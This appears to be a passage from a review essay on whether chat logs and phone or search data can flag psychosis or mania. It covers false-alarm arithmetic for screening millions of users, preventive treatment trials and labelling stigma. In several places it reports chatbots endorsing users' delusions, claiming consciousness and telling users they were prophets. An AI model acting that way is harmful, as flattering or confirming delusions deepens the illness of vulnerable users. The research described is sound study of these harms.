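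The software learned what posts looked like in healthy months and flagged months that looked different. The researchers report a "specificity" of 0.71, but they treated health as the condition to be detected, so other researchers would call this figure sensitivity. The software flagged about 35 of the 49 months before a relapse (71%) and 45 of the 72 healthy months (63%), which is barely better than flagging months at random.

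Some of the 45 false alarms may have been correct. The researchers had clinical notes for 20 of them, and 18 of those notes recorded psychotic symptoms that hadn't led to an admission. But they did not report checking the notes for healthy months that the software hadn't flagged, and those notes might have recorded symptoms just as often.

Software designed to recognise the four weeks before a relapse from the search data scored 0.71 and caught about a quarter of these periods. Birnbaum, Kulkarni and colleagues write that patients searched less as a relapse approached, yet they report averages of 168 searches in the four weeks before a relapse and 97 in the four weeks after leaving hospital. A few very heavy searchers could have raised the average before relapse, and people just out of hospital may not search as they normally would. It is therefore unclear whether searches rise before a relapse.

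These are two of ten studies, published between 2019 and 2025, that used machine learning to detect relapses of psychosis from phone, smartwatch, search or social media data. Leaving aside a smartwatch study of seven patients, sensitivity ranged from 25% to 77%. Areas under the curve ranged from 0.63 to 0.78. About 94 of every 100 alerts from the software with 77% sensitivity were false alarms. In that study, 20 of 63 patients relapsed, but only 3.7% of the data came from the days around a relapse.

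Few of these results have been replicated. Four of the ten studies used the same group of American patients, and three used patients from one project in Athens. Only the smartwatch study tested its software on a separate group, where sensitivity fell from 99% to 85%.

A newer study did better by looking for breaks in each patient's routine. In *Digital Phenotyping of Behavioral Instability*, Salom, Leong and colleagues (2026) followed 92 people with various mental health conditions through their phones for between a month and a year, and compared the breaks with 40 recorded relapses. Their algorithm scored 0.83, with the best results from combining sleep, activity and daily routine. It detected 40% of relapses at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and 61% at a rate of 10%. If it made one judgement a day, a 5% rate would produce about three false alarms every two months for each patient who was well.

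### Measuring whether speech holds together

Disorganised thinking shows in speech that drifts from one subject to another, so researchers have tried to measure the drift. Bedi, Carrillo and colleagues (2015), in *Automated analysis of free speech predicts psychosis onset in high-risk youths*, recorded interviews of about an hour with 34 people aged 14 to 27 at clinical high risk of psychosis. Five developed schizophrenia or a closely related disorder within two and a half years.

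The software gave each word a list of numbers based on which other words it tends to appear with in a large body of text. It then averaged the numbers for the words in each phrase, which produced a vector (in effect, an arrow pointing in some direction) for the phrase. The similarity of two neighbouring phrases was the cosine of the angle between their vectors, and coherence was the average over the whole interview:

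coherence = average of cos(phrase i, phrase i + 1)

"The dog chased the cat" gets a high coherence score when followed by "the cat climbed a tree" and a low one when followed by "interest rates are rising." To check the measure, the researchers shuffled sentences in chapters of *Moby-Dick*, *Pride and Prejudice* and four other books, and coherence fell as they shuffled more.

The researchers predicted psychosis from the lowest coherence between any two neighbouring phrases, the length of the longest phrase, and how often people used words such as "which" and "that". They plotted each person as a point in three dimensions and wrapped the tightest possible surface around the points for people who stayed well. The points for all five people who became psychotic lay outside it, and the researchers reported 100% accuracy.

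That figure can't be right for the test they describe. They say they left out one person at a time, drew the surface around the remaining well people and checked whether the person left out fell inside it. But any such surface has at least four corners, each a person who stayed well. With one of those people left out, the surface would no longer reach them, and the test would wrongly flag them. At least four of the 29 well people would be misclassified, so accuracy could be at most 88%. Predicting that nobody would become psychotic would have been right for 85% of participants.

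Corcoran, Carrillo and colleagues (2018), in *Language Disturbance as a Predictor of Psychosis Onset in Youth*, applied the method to transcripts from an earlier high-risk group. Their work expanded to 93 people from two sites, with 83% accuracy, according to Tan, Lieu and colleagues (2025) in *Predicting Ultra-High Risk Outcomes Using Linguistic and Acoustic Measures*. *Language abnormalities in schizophrenia* reports 79% accuracy in the test data. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how many people became psychotic.

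Later research has made coherence look less reliable. Zhang, Carrió and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Markers in At-Risk Mental States Using Natural Language Processing*, reviewed 15 studies with 1,313 participants. Three found that people at risk spoke less coherently than healthy people, one found that most at-risk people sounded much like healthy people, and one found them more coherent. Only three of the 15 were designed to test whether language predicted psychosis, and the largest at-risk group had 167 people.

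Tan and colleagues tried a much shorter test in Singapore, asking 41 people at high risk of psychosis to explain in 45 seconds why they should win a competition for the country's most interesting person. The 12 who became psychotic within a year spoke fewer words and hesitated more than the 15 whose risk symptoms later went away, but their coherence was no different. The software predicted better than chance who would recover, but not who would become psychotic.

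Similarly, *Three dimensions of speech coherence in people with early psychosis* found that most of the changes seen after a first episode of psychosis did not appear in people at very high risk. The measure may also be unreliable. *Reduced linguistic coherence in psychosis defies semantic similarity accounts* found that average similarity between consecutive words rose with coherence in English but fell with it in Chinese. A company that applied one measure to users in every language could therefore flag the wrong people.

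### What five teenagers typed before a suicidal crisis

*In their own words* (Treves, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) covers suicidal crises rather than psychosis, but its data resemble chat logs more closely than speech recordings do. An app on the phones of 223 high-risk teenagers recorded what they typed in any other app. Five of them, aged 14 to 18, were hospitalized in a suicidal crisis and had typed something in the 30 days before. The researchers compared what each of the five typed in the 10 days before admission with that teenager's average over the whole study.

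In four of the five teenagers, both suicide-related language and negative messages rose before admission. Negative messages rose most between five and ten days before, and suicide-related language rose most in the last five days. One teenager used 11 times as much suicide-related language as usual the day before admission. But the same signals also appeared when no crisis followed. Because the researchers analysed only teenagers who had been admitted to hospital, the study cannot show how many of the other teenagers had similar increases but were not admitted.

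The software counted suicide-related words without distinguishing a joke from a plan. Clinicians who read the same text also found quarrels and trouble at school that the software had missed, partly because it could not follow a conversation from one entry to the next. The app recorded only what the teenagers typed, so nobody could see the replies. Chat logs contain both sides, so the context should be easier to follow.

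Recording what people type also gives more complete data than asking them questions. Typed text was available for 96% of the days before admission, while the teenagers answered the app's questionnaires on only about a third of those days.

### Candidate signals in chatbot use

Each signal below corresponds to a known symptom, but nobody appears to have tested whether finding any of them in chat logs predicts psychosis or mania.

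| Signal in chatbot use | Symptom it could reflect | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions late at night | Sleeplessness, or the reduced need for sleep in mania | Tested elsewhere, with mixed results: night-time Facebook posts rose before relapse, but night-time searches fell before a first admission |
| A sudden rise in messages | Pressured speech (fast talk that is hard to interrupt) and raised energy in mania | Tested in searches, which did not rise before a first admission; conjecture for mania |
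| Fewer and fewer topics | Preoccupation with one idea | Conjecture, though patients wrote less about work, friends and health on Facebook before a relapse |
| Talk of hidden messages | Ideas of reference (believing that ordinary events carry personal messages) | Linked to psychosis risk in a one-off survey; conjecture as a warning sign |
| Loosening language | Disorganised thinking | Tested in recorded speech, with conflicting results |
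| Giving the chatbot a special role | Delusions about the chatbot, or isolation | Seen in surveys and in logs from people who were harmed; conjecture as a warning sign |

Night-time sessions and message counts are the easiest signs to measure, because software needs only the times of the messages, not their content. They also have the greatest number of innocent explanations, such as exams, a newborn baby or a night shift. A rise in messages combined with less time offline at night would be more specific to mania, since people who are just busy usually catch up on sleep, but this combination is also untested.

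Talk of hidden messages is much closer to a symptom of psychosis than heavy chatbot use is. In Buck and Maheux's survey, young adults at elevated risk of psychosis were more likely to say that AI helped them interpret such messages. Software would have to read the conversations to find these beliefs, and it would also flag novelists, people playing games and people asking about a relative's delusions.

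The speech measures would probably work poorly on chat logs without changes. If someone asked about a recipe and then about a tax form, the coherence formula would give the two messages a low score, even though changing topics this way is normal. A growing preoccupation would also make consecutive messages more alike, raising the coherence score just when increasingly disorganized language should lower it. Software would need separate measures of preoccupation and disorganization, preferably ones that take the chatbot's replies into account.

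A user who starts to give the chatbot a special role, such as that of a spirit, may be developing a delusion or repeating what the chatbot wrote. The chatbots in the logs that Moore's team studied often claimed or implied that they were conscious, so software would have to record who raised the idea first.

A fall in use might also be a warning sign, as it seemed to be in the Québec cohort. Software that checked only for heavy use would miss people whose illness began with withdrawal.

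### Judging trajectories over single messages

Clinicians who have treated people with chatbot-related delusions think the course of a conversation matters more than any one message. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, point out that a person can lose sleep, withdraw from friends and think about little but the chatbot without either side writing anything obviously dangerous. They compare judging a conversation only by its end to aiming an alcohol programme only at people who already have jaundice.

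Some researchers are mainly concerned with how companies test chatbots. Many tests last about five exchanges, while harmful conversations can run to hundreds over days or weeks. They want testers to record when the first worrying sign appears, whether the user becomes more certain, and whether the chatbot keeps challenging a false belief. The same approach could be used to look for signs of illness in a user. For example, someone might write "maybe these numbers mean something" on Monday and "I know who is sending them" two weeks later. Comparing the messages shows that the person has become more certain.

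Morrin and colleagues also warn against reading a person's state of mind from a transcript. Two people can type the same words while one is calm and the other is highly agitated, and some of the patients at greatest risk say the least. The researchers suggest asking users after a conversation how certain they are of their beliefs, whether they would consider evidence against them, and how strongly they want to continue, then recording how they sleep that night. This is sensible for volunteers, but someone who has begun to distrust everyone is unlikely to answer the questions.

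The argument fits the evidence for comparing people with their own past, but nobody has shown that changes in a person's chat logs over time predict illness better than single messages do. Testing this would require medical records that show when people fell ill.

### Matching chat logs with medical records

UCSF psychiatrists, including Sarma and Pierre, have planned a study with Stanford that would compare patients' chat logs with their psychiatric history and treatment, and look for markers of an acute crisis. López González describes it as one of the first studies to review the chat logs of patients with mental illness. When López González wrote about it, the study was due to start later that year. The team does not appear to have published results yet.

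Comparing chat logs with patient records could help show whether heavy use or the first symptoms came earlier, which case reports leave open. If a patient's records show suspicion and poor sleep from March, and the logs show that chatbot use climbed from May, the use could not have started that illness, though it could have made it worse. If use climbed in January, it might have contributed to the illness, but an illness that nobody had yet noticed could also have caused the increase in use. Researchers could learn the most about patients with several episodes, by checking whether the same change in use came before each one.

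A study could compare patients whose chatbots agreed with their suspicions to patients whose chatbots questioned those suspicions. The two groups would need to have been equally ill when the conversations began, because people with stronger delusions may draw more agreement from a chatbot.

A study of patients alone can't show how often healthy people use chatbots in the same way. If 60% of patients chatted past 3 a.m. in the month before a crisis, but 50% of students did the same during exams, late-night chatting would be a weak warning sign. To measure specificity, researchers would need logs from people of the same age who used chatbots as heavily and stayed well. They would also need to know who declined to share their logs or had deleted them, because patients who believe someone is watching them have a strong reason to refuse.

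## Screening millions of users and counting the false alarms

Almost all chatbot users are well, so a company that screened all its users for psychosis would raise far more false alarms than true ones unless its software almost never flagged a healthy person. Calculating the number of false alarms requires an estimate of how many users show signs of illness, and OpenAI published one in October 2025.

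According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.07% of the people active on ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania, and about 0.01% of messages contain such signs. The newsletter Platformer multiplied the first figure by ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users and got 560,000 people. By September 2026 ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). The same percentage of a billion is 700,000, but OpenAI does not appear to have updated the percentage since 2025.

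### What OpenAI counted

OpenAI warned that these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the figures a great deal. Suppose 5 in every 10,000 users show signs, and software finds all of them but also wrongly flags 2 in every 10,000 of the rest. The measured rate is 0.07%. If a new version wrongly flags 9 in 10,000, the rate doubles to 0.14%, although nobody's health has changed.

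OpenAI compared finding unsafe conversations to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. When a disease is that rare, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI wrote that it has to accept some false alarms to find a useful share of the unsafe conversations.

It did not publish how often its flags were right, or how many cases they missed. The 0.07% does reveal something about the software, though. If it is simply the share of users flagged, a specificity of 99% is impossible, because false alarms alone would then come to 1% of users. The specificity must have been at least 99.93%, and if it was exactly that, every flag was false. (This limit would not apply if people at OpenAI checked a sample of the flags and corrected the total.)

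In the same post, OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 92% of a set of difficult mental health conversations, up from 27% for the previous version. These scores rate the chatbot's replies, not the accuracy of detection. OpenAI explains in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that it built the test around cases its models were handling badly, so the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

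### Signs in text are not diagnoses

Few of the people OpenAI counted could have been at the start of a psychotic illness. Di Forti's team found rates in Bologna and London on either side of 30 first psychotic episodes per 100,000 people a year. At a rate of 30, if each person showed signs in their chats for three months, about 7.5 of every 100,000 users would be showing them at any one time. OpenAI counted 70 per 100,000. Even if the signs lasted a year, first episodes would account for fewer than half of the 70. The others must include people with a long-standing illness, people with mania, and people who are not ill.

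Healthy people write many of the same things as ill people. Of the 19 people whose chat logs Moore and colleagues studied, nine had developed pseudoscientific theories, on subjects such as faster-than-light travel, and nine had discussed whether the AI was sentient. Six had taken up rituals and four felt they had supernatural powers. A science-fiction writer, a philosophy student and a member of a small religious group could between them write about most of these things, and so could someone who is joking or testing what the chatbot will agree to. A psychiatrist would ask whether the person is sleeping, whether they can still doubt the belief, and whether their friends share it, but a conversation may contain none of this information.

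The closest newer figure comes from Anthropic's study of conversations with Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found a severe potential for distorting the user's view of reality in 0.076% of conversations from one week in December 2025, or "roughly 1 in 1,300". The similarity to OpenAI's 0.07% is a coincidence, because OpenAI counted people who showed signs, while Sharma and colleagues counted conversations and rated what the chatbot did, such as confirming a delusional belief or making up information. Someone who had 20 such conversations in a week would appear 20 times in a count like Anthropic's and once in a count like OpenAI's.

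Their category is also broad. In some of the conversations they rated moderate or severe, a chatbot interpreted tarot cards or declared that a third person was "clearly a narcissist". In others, a chatbot assured users that they were prophets. Sharma and colleagues rated about one conversation in 300 as showing severe vulnerability, but that rating covers any acute crisis.

### The predictive value, step by step

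Suppose a company had software that recognised the signs OpenAI counted with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, and take 0.07% as the true share of users who show them. Among one million weekly users:

1. 700 people show signs and 999,300 do not.
2. The software flags 90% of the 700, which is 630 people, and misses 70.
3. It also flags 1% of the 999,300, which is 9,993 people.
4. The positive predictive value is 630 ÷ (630 + 9,993), or about 6%.

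Among 800 million users, the software would correctly flag about 500,000 people and wrongly flag 8 million every week. Higher sensitivity would hardly help, because finding all 700 affected people in every million users would raise the predictive value only to 6.5%.

For half the flags to be right, the software could wrongly flag no more than 630 of the 999,300 people without signs, or 0.063%, so its specificity would have to be about 99.94%.

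| Specificity (sensitivity 90%) | False flags per million users | False flags among 800 million | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9,993 | 8 million | 6% |
| 99.9% | 999 | 800,000 | 39% |
| 99.94% | 600 | 480,000 | 51% |
| 99.99% | 100 | 80,000 | 86% |

All of this happens in a single week. If false alarms were spread randomly among well users, a weekly specificity of 99% would give 41% of them at least one false alarm a year. In practice, the same thriller writers would probably trigger the software repeatedly, so fewer people would receive false alarms, but those people would receive many.

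Software that judges messages one at a time is more likely to wrongly flag people who send more of them. If it wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000, then in a week it will flag about 2% of healthy people who send 20 messages and about half of those who send 700. Heavy users would look sicker only because the software had more chances to make a mistake about them. A company that compared alerts with hours of use could find a strong link between heavy use and psychosis that its software's mistakes had created.

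Screening single messages also misses real cases, since even in the logs of delusional conversations only about 15% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) reports that the chatbots endorsed a delusion in 28.6% of their messages. Software that read both sides would have more evidence, but it would also flag healthy people whose chatbots flatter them.

### Flagging people by how much they use a chatbot

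Heavy use is the easiest sign to screen for, because a company can count sessions without reading them. In the survey by Buck and Maheux, 22.0% of the elevated-risk group and 9.9% of the others used chatbots several times a day. Suppose that people who will have a first psychotic episode within a year use chatbots like the first group, and everyone else like the second. Of 100,000 users, 30 will fall ill. Flagging everyone who uses chatbots several times a day would pick out six or seven of them, along with about 9,900 people who will stay well. About one in 1,500 flagged users would fall ill that year, compared with one in 3,850 of the others.

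That answer assumes a rate of 30 per 100,000, but nobody has measured the rate among chatbot users. Buck and Maheux's respondents were near the peak age for a first episode, and if their rate were 60 per 100,000, one flagged user in 750 would fall ill. The answer also assumes, more doubtfully, that people who are about to fall ill use chatbots as the elevated-risk group does. They may use them much more, or withdraw from them.

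Even if every future patient used a chatbot several times a day, only about one in 330 flagged users would fall ill.

Following up with the interview that high-risk clinics use would still leave thousands of false alarms. Oliver and colleagues measured its sensitivity at 93% and its specificity at 58%. At those rates, clinicians would spend several hours with each of 9,900 people and pick out about 4,200, of whom six would fall ill within the year. Clinicians would probably make fewer mistakes with ordinary users than with the troubled people on whom researchers tested the interview, but each interview would take just as long.

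### Fewer false alarms, more missed cases

A company can reduce false alarms in several ways, but each of them misses some of the people it hopes to find. The table again starts from 700 people with signs among a million users. The error rates are invented.

| Rule | People found | People missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone (sensitivity 90%, specificity 99%) | 630 | 70 | 9,993 | 6% |
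| The same software on a stricter setting (60%, 99.9%) | 420 | 280 | 999 | 30% |
| Software, then a second check of everyone flagged (90%, 95%) | 567 | 133 | 500 | 53% |
| Software plus a second sign, which 60% of ill and 5% of well people show | 378 | 322 | 500 | 43% |

A second check gives the best calculated results, raising the predictive value from 6% to 53% while missing only 63 more people. But the calculation assumes that the two checks make mistakes about different people. A reviewer who reads the same transcript as the software may wrongly flag the same novelist. A phone call or a questionnaire would add new information.

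Among 800 million users, the second check would have to cover 8.5 million flagged people a week. At five minutes each, that would take about 17,700 full-time reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it already has to read. The reviewers would also sometimes disagree. When OpenAI had clinicians judge whether a chatbot's replies to distressed users were desirable, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time.

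Software can do the second check too, as it did in Anthropic's study. A cheap model first discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, and a more capable model rated the rest. The cheap model kept almost 90% of the conversations that mattered, so the better model never rated about a tenth of them. Sharma and colleagues also report that more than 95% of the better model's ratings fell within one level of a human's. The scale has only four levels, so this measure counts a severe case rated as moderate as a success. That standard is good enough for estimating how common something is across 1.5 million conversations, but loose for deciding whom to warn.

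Screening only known patients raises the base rate. At the upper end of the estimates, 28% of people with a psychotic disorder relapse within a year, or about 27 of every 1,000 in a given month. The invented software would flag 24 of those 27 and 10 of the others, so 71% of its flags would be right. Real software is much less accurate. Using phone data, Salom's team detected 40% of relapses at a false-alarm rate of 5%. If those rates held for one verdict a month on each patient, the software would flag 11 people who were about to relapse and 49 who were not, so 18% of its flags would be right. A flag might still justify a phone call from a clinic that already knows the patient.

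A programme that screened only people with a record of psychosis would miss those having a first episode. At Vanderbilt, most patients with chatbot-linked psychosis were in their first episode. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 accounts of harm, about half from chatbot users and half from people close to them. Delusions were described in 55% of the accounts, but only 5.9% mentioned earlier psychosis and 32.4% mentioned any earlier mental illness. The true shares may be higher, since people leave things out and the accounts come from volunteers. Even so, such a programme would probably have overlooked most of the people in these accounts.

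A screening rule that compares people with their own past use avoids flagging those who have always used chatbots heavily. Suppose that in any month, 1% of well people suddenly change how they use a chatbot, and that 20% of people do so in the month before a first episode. Of 100,000 users, 2.5 will fall ill in the coming month. About one in 2,000 flagged users would be among them, compared with about one in 18,000 if the rule looked for frequent use over the same month. That is nine times better but still far too low to act on by itself. The rule would also miss four out of five people who fall ill.

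OpenAI has begun to connect a person's separate conversations through "safety summaries", short notes about earlier worrying messages that ChatGPT can draw on later (OpenAI, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, 2026). They cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but not psychosis. OpenAI keeps them only for a limited time, so they could not record a change that took two years.

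**Requiring two signs** at once helps less if healthy people often show both. The table assumes that 5% of the people wrongly flagged by the software also show the second sign, such as chatting most of the night. But people who write conspiracy thrillers may well write them at night. If 20% of those wrongly flagged chatted most of the night, there would be about 2,000 false alarms instead of 500, and only 16% of the flags would be correct. A second sign can also be rarer among ill people than one would expect. Of the 185 accounts of harm, 15.7% mentioned lost sleep and 13.0% mentioned compulsive chatbot use. Some people surely had these problems without mentioning them, but a rule that required either sign could miss most of the cases.

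### A comparison with suicide detection

Screening for suicidal thoughts is easier. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, about twice the share with signs of psychosis or mania. Some users are in both groups, so the two figures cannot be added. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, about 12% of flags for suicide risk would be correct. Raising the specificity to about 99.87% would make half of them correct.

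Suicide risk is also easier to recognise in the text than psychosis. Someone who writes that they plan to kill themselves tonight has stated the emergency directly, and a reviewer who reads the conversation can often tell that it is serious. Someone who writes that the neighbours are sending signals presents this as a fact about the neighbours, and would probably say no if a reviewer asked whether they were ill.

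The accuracy of suicide detection in practice is harder to establish. Social networks such as Facebook also look for users at risk, but a fair comparison would require knowing what share of each platform's alerts were right and what share of crises it missed. OpenAI does not appear to have published either figure for ChatGPT. OpenAI says that trained people review each alert before it goes to a user's chosen contact, and that it aims to finish the review within an hour. It acknowledges that an alert may not reflect exactly what the person is going through.

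Human reviewers can remove false alarms, but they cannot find people the software never flagged. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report on this kind of failure. OpenAI also made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline to compare them with (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). Without one, people outside the company cannot tell whether 200 is many or few.

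OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). Totals of alerts and referrals would not be enough to judge a screening system. OpenAI would also have to follow up a sample of the people it did not flag, because that is the only way to count the cases it missed.

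## What early treatment achieves and what labelling costs

Suppose a heavy chatbot user is correctly identified as having the mild, shifting suspicions that count as clinical high risk. For more than twenty years, researchers have tested preventive treatments on people with such suspicions, but they still disagree about whether any treatment prevents psychosis better than attentive ordinary care.

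### What the trials compared

Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured talking therapy, has been tested in the most trials. Davies, Cipriani and colleagues (2018), in *Lack of evidence to favor specific preventive interventions in psychosis*, describe the usual version. The therapist and patient choose a problem to work on, discuss how many people have odd experiences, and test worrying beliefs with small experiments. Someone who thinks a chatbot is sending coded hints might ask it the same question from a friend's account and compare the replies. A Dutch version adds exercises on habits of thought that feed paranoia and encouragement to stay in school or work and use less cannabis.

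The comparison groups get help too, because the participants have come to a clinic in distress and researchers consider it unethical to give them nothing. They typically receive needs-based care, which varies by clinic and can include supportive conversations, help with housing or school, advice for the family, medicines other than antipsychotics, and a crisis plan. The trials therefore measure only what CBT or a drug adds to this care. For someone who confides only in a chatbot, the more relevant comparison is between decent care and no care, which the trials can't provide.

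### Cognitive behavioural therapy

The estimated benefit of preventive treatment for people at high risk of psychosis has shrunk as the evidence has grown. *Preventing a first episode of psychosis* (van der Gaag, Smit and colleagues, 2013) pooled trials of several kinds of treatment and found that treatment roughly halved the risk of psychosis. *Preventive interventions for individuals at ultra high risk for psychosis* (Mei, van der Gaag and colleagues, 2021) found a similar reduction for cognitive behavioural therapy alone. *Preventing psychosis in people at clinical high risk* (Minichino, Davies and colleagues, 2025) added three large trials from 2023, and the benefit was no longer statistically clear.

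| Analysis | Treatment | Effect on psychosis at 12 months (95% interval) | Number needed to treat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | All kinds | Risk ratio 0.46 (0.33 to 0.64) | 9 |
| 2021 | CBT, 7 trials | Risk ratio 0.52 (0.33 to 0.82) | 16 |
| 2025 | CBT, 9 trials | Odds ratio 0.64 (0.39 to 1.06) | About 20, if 15% of the comparison group become psychotic |

The figure of 20 is calculated from the odds ratio, and its interval runs from 12 to a slight increase in risk. CBT looked better than the comparison care at 18 months, but only three older trials followed people that long. Minichino and colleagues found no lasting advantage for any treatment on symptoms or daily functioning.

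One suggestion is that ordinary care in specialist clinics is now so good that CBT adds little. If so, needs-based care may itself prevent psychosis. *Annual Research Review*, which covers psychosis in children and adolescents, cites evidence against this. Clinics that provided comprehensive psychological treatment had about the same rates of transition to psychosis as research cohorts that received none, so the fall in rates is more likely due to changes in who gets referred.

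Reviewers also disagree about individual trials. Mei and colleagues gave an Italian trial of 58 people 97 points out of 100 for quality, the highest score in their review. Minichino and colleagues excluded the same trial from their calculations because they judged it to be at high risk of bias.

van der Gaag, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *The Staging Model in Psychosis and Preventive Interventions*, still favour CBT. Van der Gaag designed the Dutch version and several of the co-authors ran trials of preventive treatment, so they are not neutral, but one of their complaints is fair. The sceptics' calculations show that the trials could reliably detect a halving of risk, and a smaller benefit could still be worth having. Mei and colleagues point out that doctors prescribe statins although 72 people must take them to prevent one cardiovascular event. (A daily tablet does ask less of a patient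 than six months of therapy.) I think a modest benefit is more likely than none, though the trials can't rule out none.

Davies and colleagues compared the treatments in a network meta-analysis, a method that can estimate how CBT would do against fish oil from trials that compared each with ordinary care. Across 16 trials with 2,035 patients, no treatment was clearly better than another at 6 or 12 months. But the trials included only about 20 direct comparisons, while the 11 treatments make 55 possible pairs. Nobody can yet rank the treatments, but this doesn't show that they all work equally well or that none works.

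The number needed to treat also depends on how likely people are to fall ill. In the earlier example of screening frequent chatbot users, only about six of the 4,200 people clinicians picked out would become psychotic within a year. Even if CBT halved their risk, therapists would have to treat nearly 1,500 people to prevent one case.

### Fish oil, antipsychotics and the guidelines

Omega-3 fatty acids, found in fish oil, once looked like the ideal preventive treatment because they are safe and carry no stigma. In an Austrian trial of 81 young people, 2 of the 41 who took them for three months became psychotic within a year, compared with 11 of the 40 who took a placebo. This meant one case prevented for every four to five people treated, and the difference lasted for years. Two larger trials then found no benefit. In the larger of these, with 304 participants, the risk ratio for psychosis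 was 1.12 (confidence interval 0.58 to 2.16). Both groups also received therapy-based case management, which could have hidden a small effect but probably not one as large as in the Austrian trial.

Trials have not clearly shown that antipsychotic drugs prevent psychosis. In an early trial, 5 of 31 people on olanzapine became psychotic within a year, compared with 11 of 29 on placebo. When Minichino and colleagues pooled the antipsychotic trials, the odds ratio at 12 months was 0.87, with an interval from 0.32 to 2.32, which is compatible with either benefit or harm. Risperidone combined with CBT did better than ordinary care at 6 months but not clearly at 12, which is what we would expect if the treatment delayed psychosis without preventing it.

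The British guideline body NICE rules out antipsychotics to prevent psychosis, while European guidance accepts them when symptoms are severe and getting worse. Germany's guideline of October 2025 falls in between. According to *Die neue S3-Leitlinie Schizophrenie (living) 2025* (Halms, Gaebel and colleagues, 2026), doctors should not offer antipsychotics for prevention, but may add a low dose for a time if CBT is not enough and symptoms are increasing. The guideline group also lowered its recommendation for CBT from grade A to grade B, citing a network meta-analysis, but kept the recommendation partly because people at high risk have few alternatives.

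The newest studies don't change this picture much. In *Psychoeducation for Youth at Clinical High-Risk of Psychosis* (Addington, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 54 young people began eight sessions of teaching about their condition. The 48 who were reassessed had milder symptoms and less distress, but many people at high risk improve anyway, and the researchers report no comparison group.

*Transition rates to schizophrenia and early intervention effectiveness* reports a clearer result from an Egyptian trial of 1,000 patients who had recently had a psychosis that was brief or brought on by drugs. Half received weekly CBT, monthly family sessions and low-dose risperidone, and the rest received standard antipsychotic treatment. The hazard ratio for developing schizophrenia within two years was 0.61, and the fuller package prevented roughly one case for every nine people who received it. This trial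 may be the better guide for patients like the man in London whose chatbot endorsed his drug-induced mania, since he reached doctors only after he had lost touch with reality.

### Does it help to treat psychosis sooner?

Even if nobody can prevent a first episode, a warning could shorten the time a person spends psychotic before treatment starts. Patients who wait longer tend to have worse symptoms and a lower chance of remission. The delay might cause these worse outcomes, or it might be a sign of an illness that is harder to treat anyway, perhaps because it developed slowly and made the person withdraw.

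A third possibility is lead-time bias. Two people could develop psychosis at 20 and decline at the same pace over the next three years, with one entering hospital at 20 and the other at 22. Two years after admission, the first is 22 and still declining, while the second is 24 and at their lowest point. The second looks worse only because they were assessed later in the illness.

*Lead-Time Bias Confounds Association between Duration of Untreated Psychosis and Illness Course* (2020) tested this with 287 people with schizophrenia or a related disorder, some of whom researchers followed for 20 years after their first admission. Patients with long and short delays declined by similar amounts. Once the researchers counted time from the start of the psychosis, the delay no longer predicted the course of the illness. They conclude that the delay reflects how far the illness has progressed, which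 would make it a marker. The study measured delay until a first hospital admission, so it excluded people who never needed one. Those who dropped out may also have differed from those who stayed.

A stronger test is to shorten the delay before treatment and measure the outcomes. *Services to improve outcomes in severe mental disorders* reports that the TIPS study did this and still found effects on functioning ten years later. Lead-time bias is a poor explanation for that result, because a head start of a few months should matter little after ten years. However, early detection can also bring in milder cases, which would make it look more effective than it is.

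Salazar de Pablo, Guinart and colleagues (2024), in *Duration of Untreated Psychosis and Outcomes in First-Episode Psychosis*, reviewed 33 studies of services meant to find or treat people earlier. The services shortened the delay before treatment by only 0.17 of a standard deviation. With early detection alone, patients entered care with somewhat better functioning but no clear difference in symptoms. Specialist care after the first episode did more, improving quality of life by 0.60 of a standard deviation and employment by 0.43, and reducing relapses. The delay may have barely shrunk partly because outreach also finds people who have been ill for years and would never otherwise have come forward, which raises the average.

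So the best evidence concerns what happens after someone reaches a good service. An alert that leads a newly psychotic person to such a service could do a lot of good, even if starting treatment a few weeks earlier makes no difference in itself.

### What it costs to be told

People can feel relieved to be told they are at risk of psychosis. According to van der Gaag and colleagues, they value having someone take their odd experiences seriously, learning that they are not psychotic, and getting access to a specialist service. But psychosis also frightens people, and in studies of public attitudes, an at-risk label provokes about as much fear and desire to keep one's distance as "schizophrenia" does.

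Yang, Grivel and colleagues (2025), in *Parsing stigma's relationship with the psychosocial functioning of youth*, tried to separate the stigma of the label from the stigma of the symptoms. They recruited 150 people at three American high-risk clinics, most of whom had learned of their status within the past month, and analysed the 113 who knew they were at risk. Each answered the same questions once about the label and once about the symptoms.

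| Average score | About the symptoms | About the label |
|---|---|---|
| Shame (3 to 12) | 7.0 | 6.3 |
| Secrecy (0 to 5) | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| Unfair treatment (5 to 25) | 10.0 | 9.7 |

People felt more ashamed of their symptoms than of the label, but were more secretive about the label. Eight of the nine clear links between stigma and low self-esteem, lost support or poorer quality of life involved the symptoms. The ninth was between unfair treatment because of the label and lower self-esteem. In an earlier study of 38 people by the same group, stigma about the label was associated with anxiety, and stigma about symptoms with depression.

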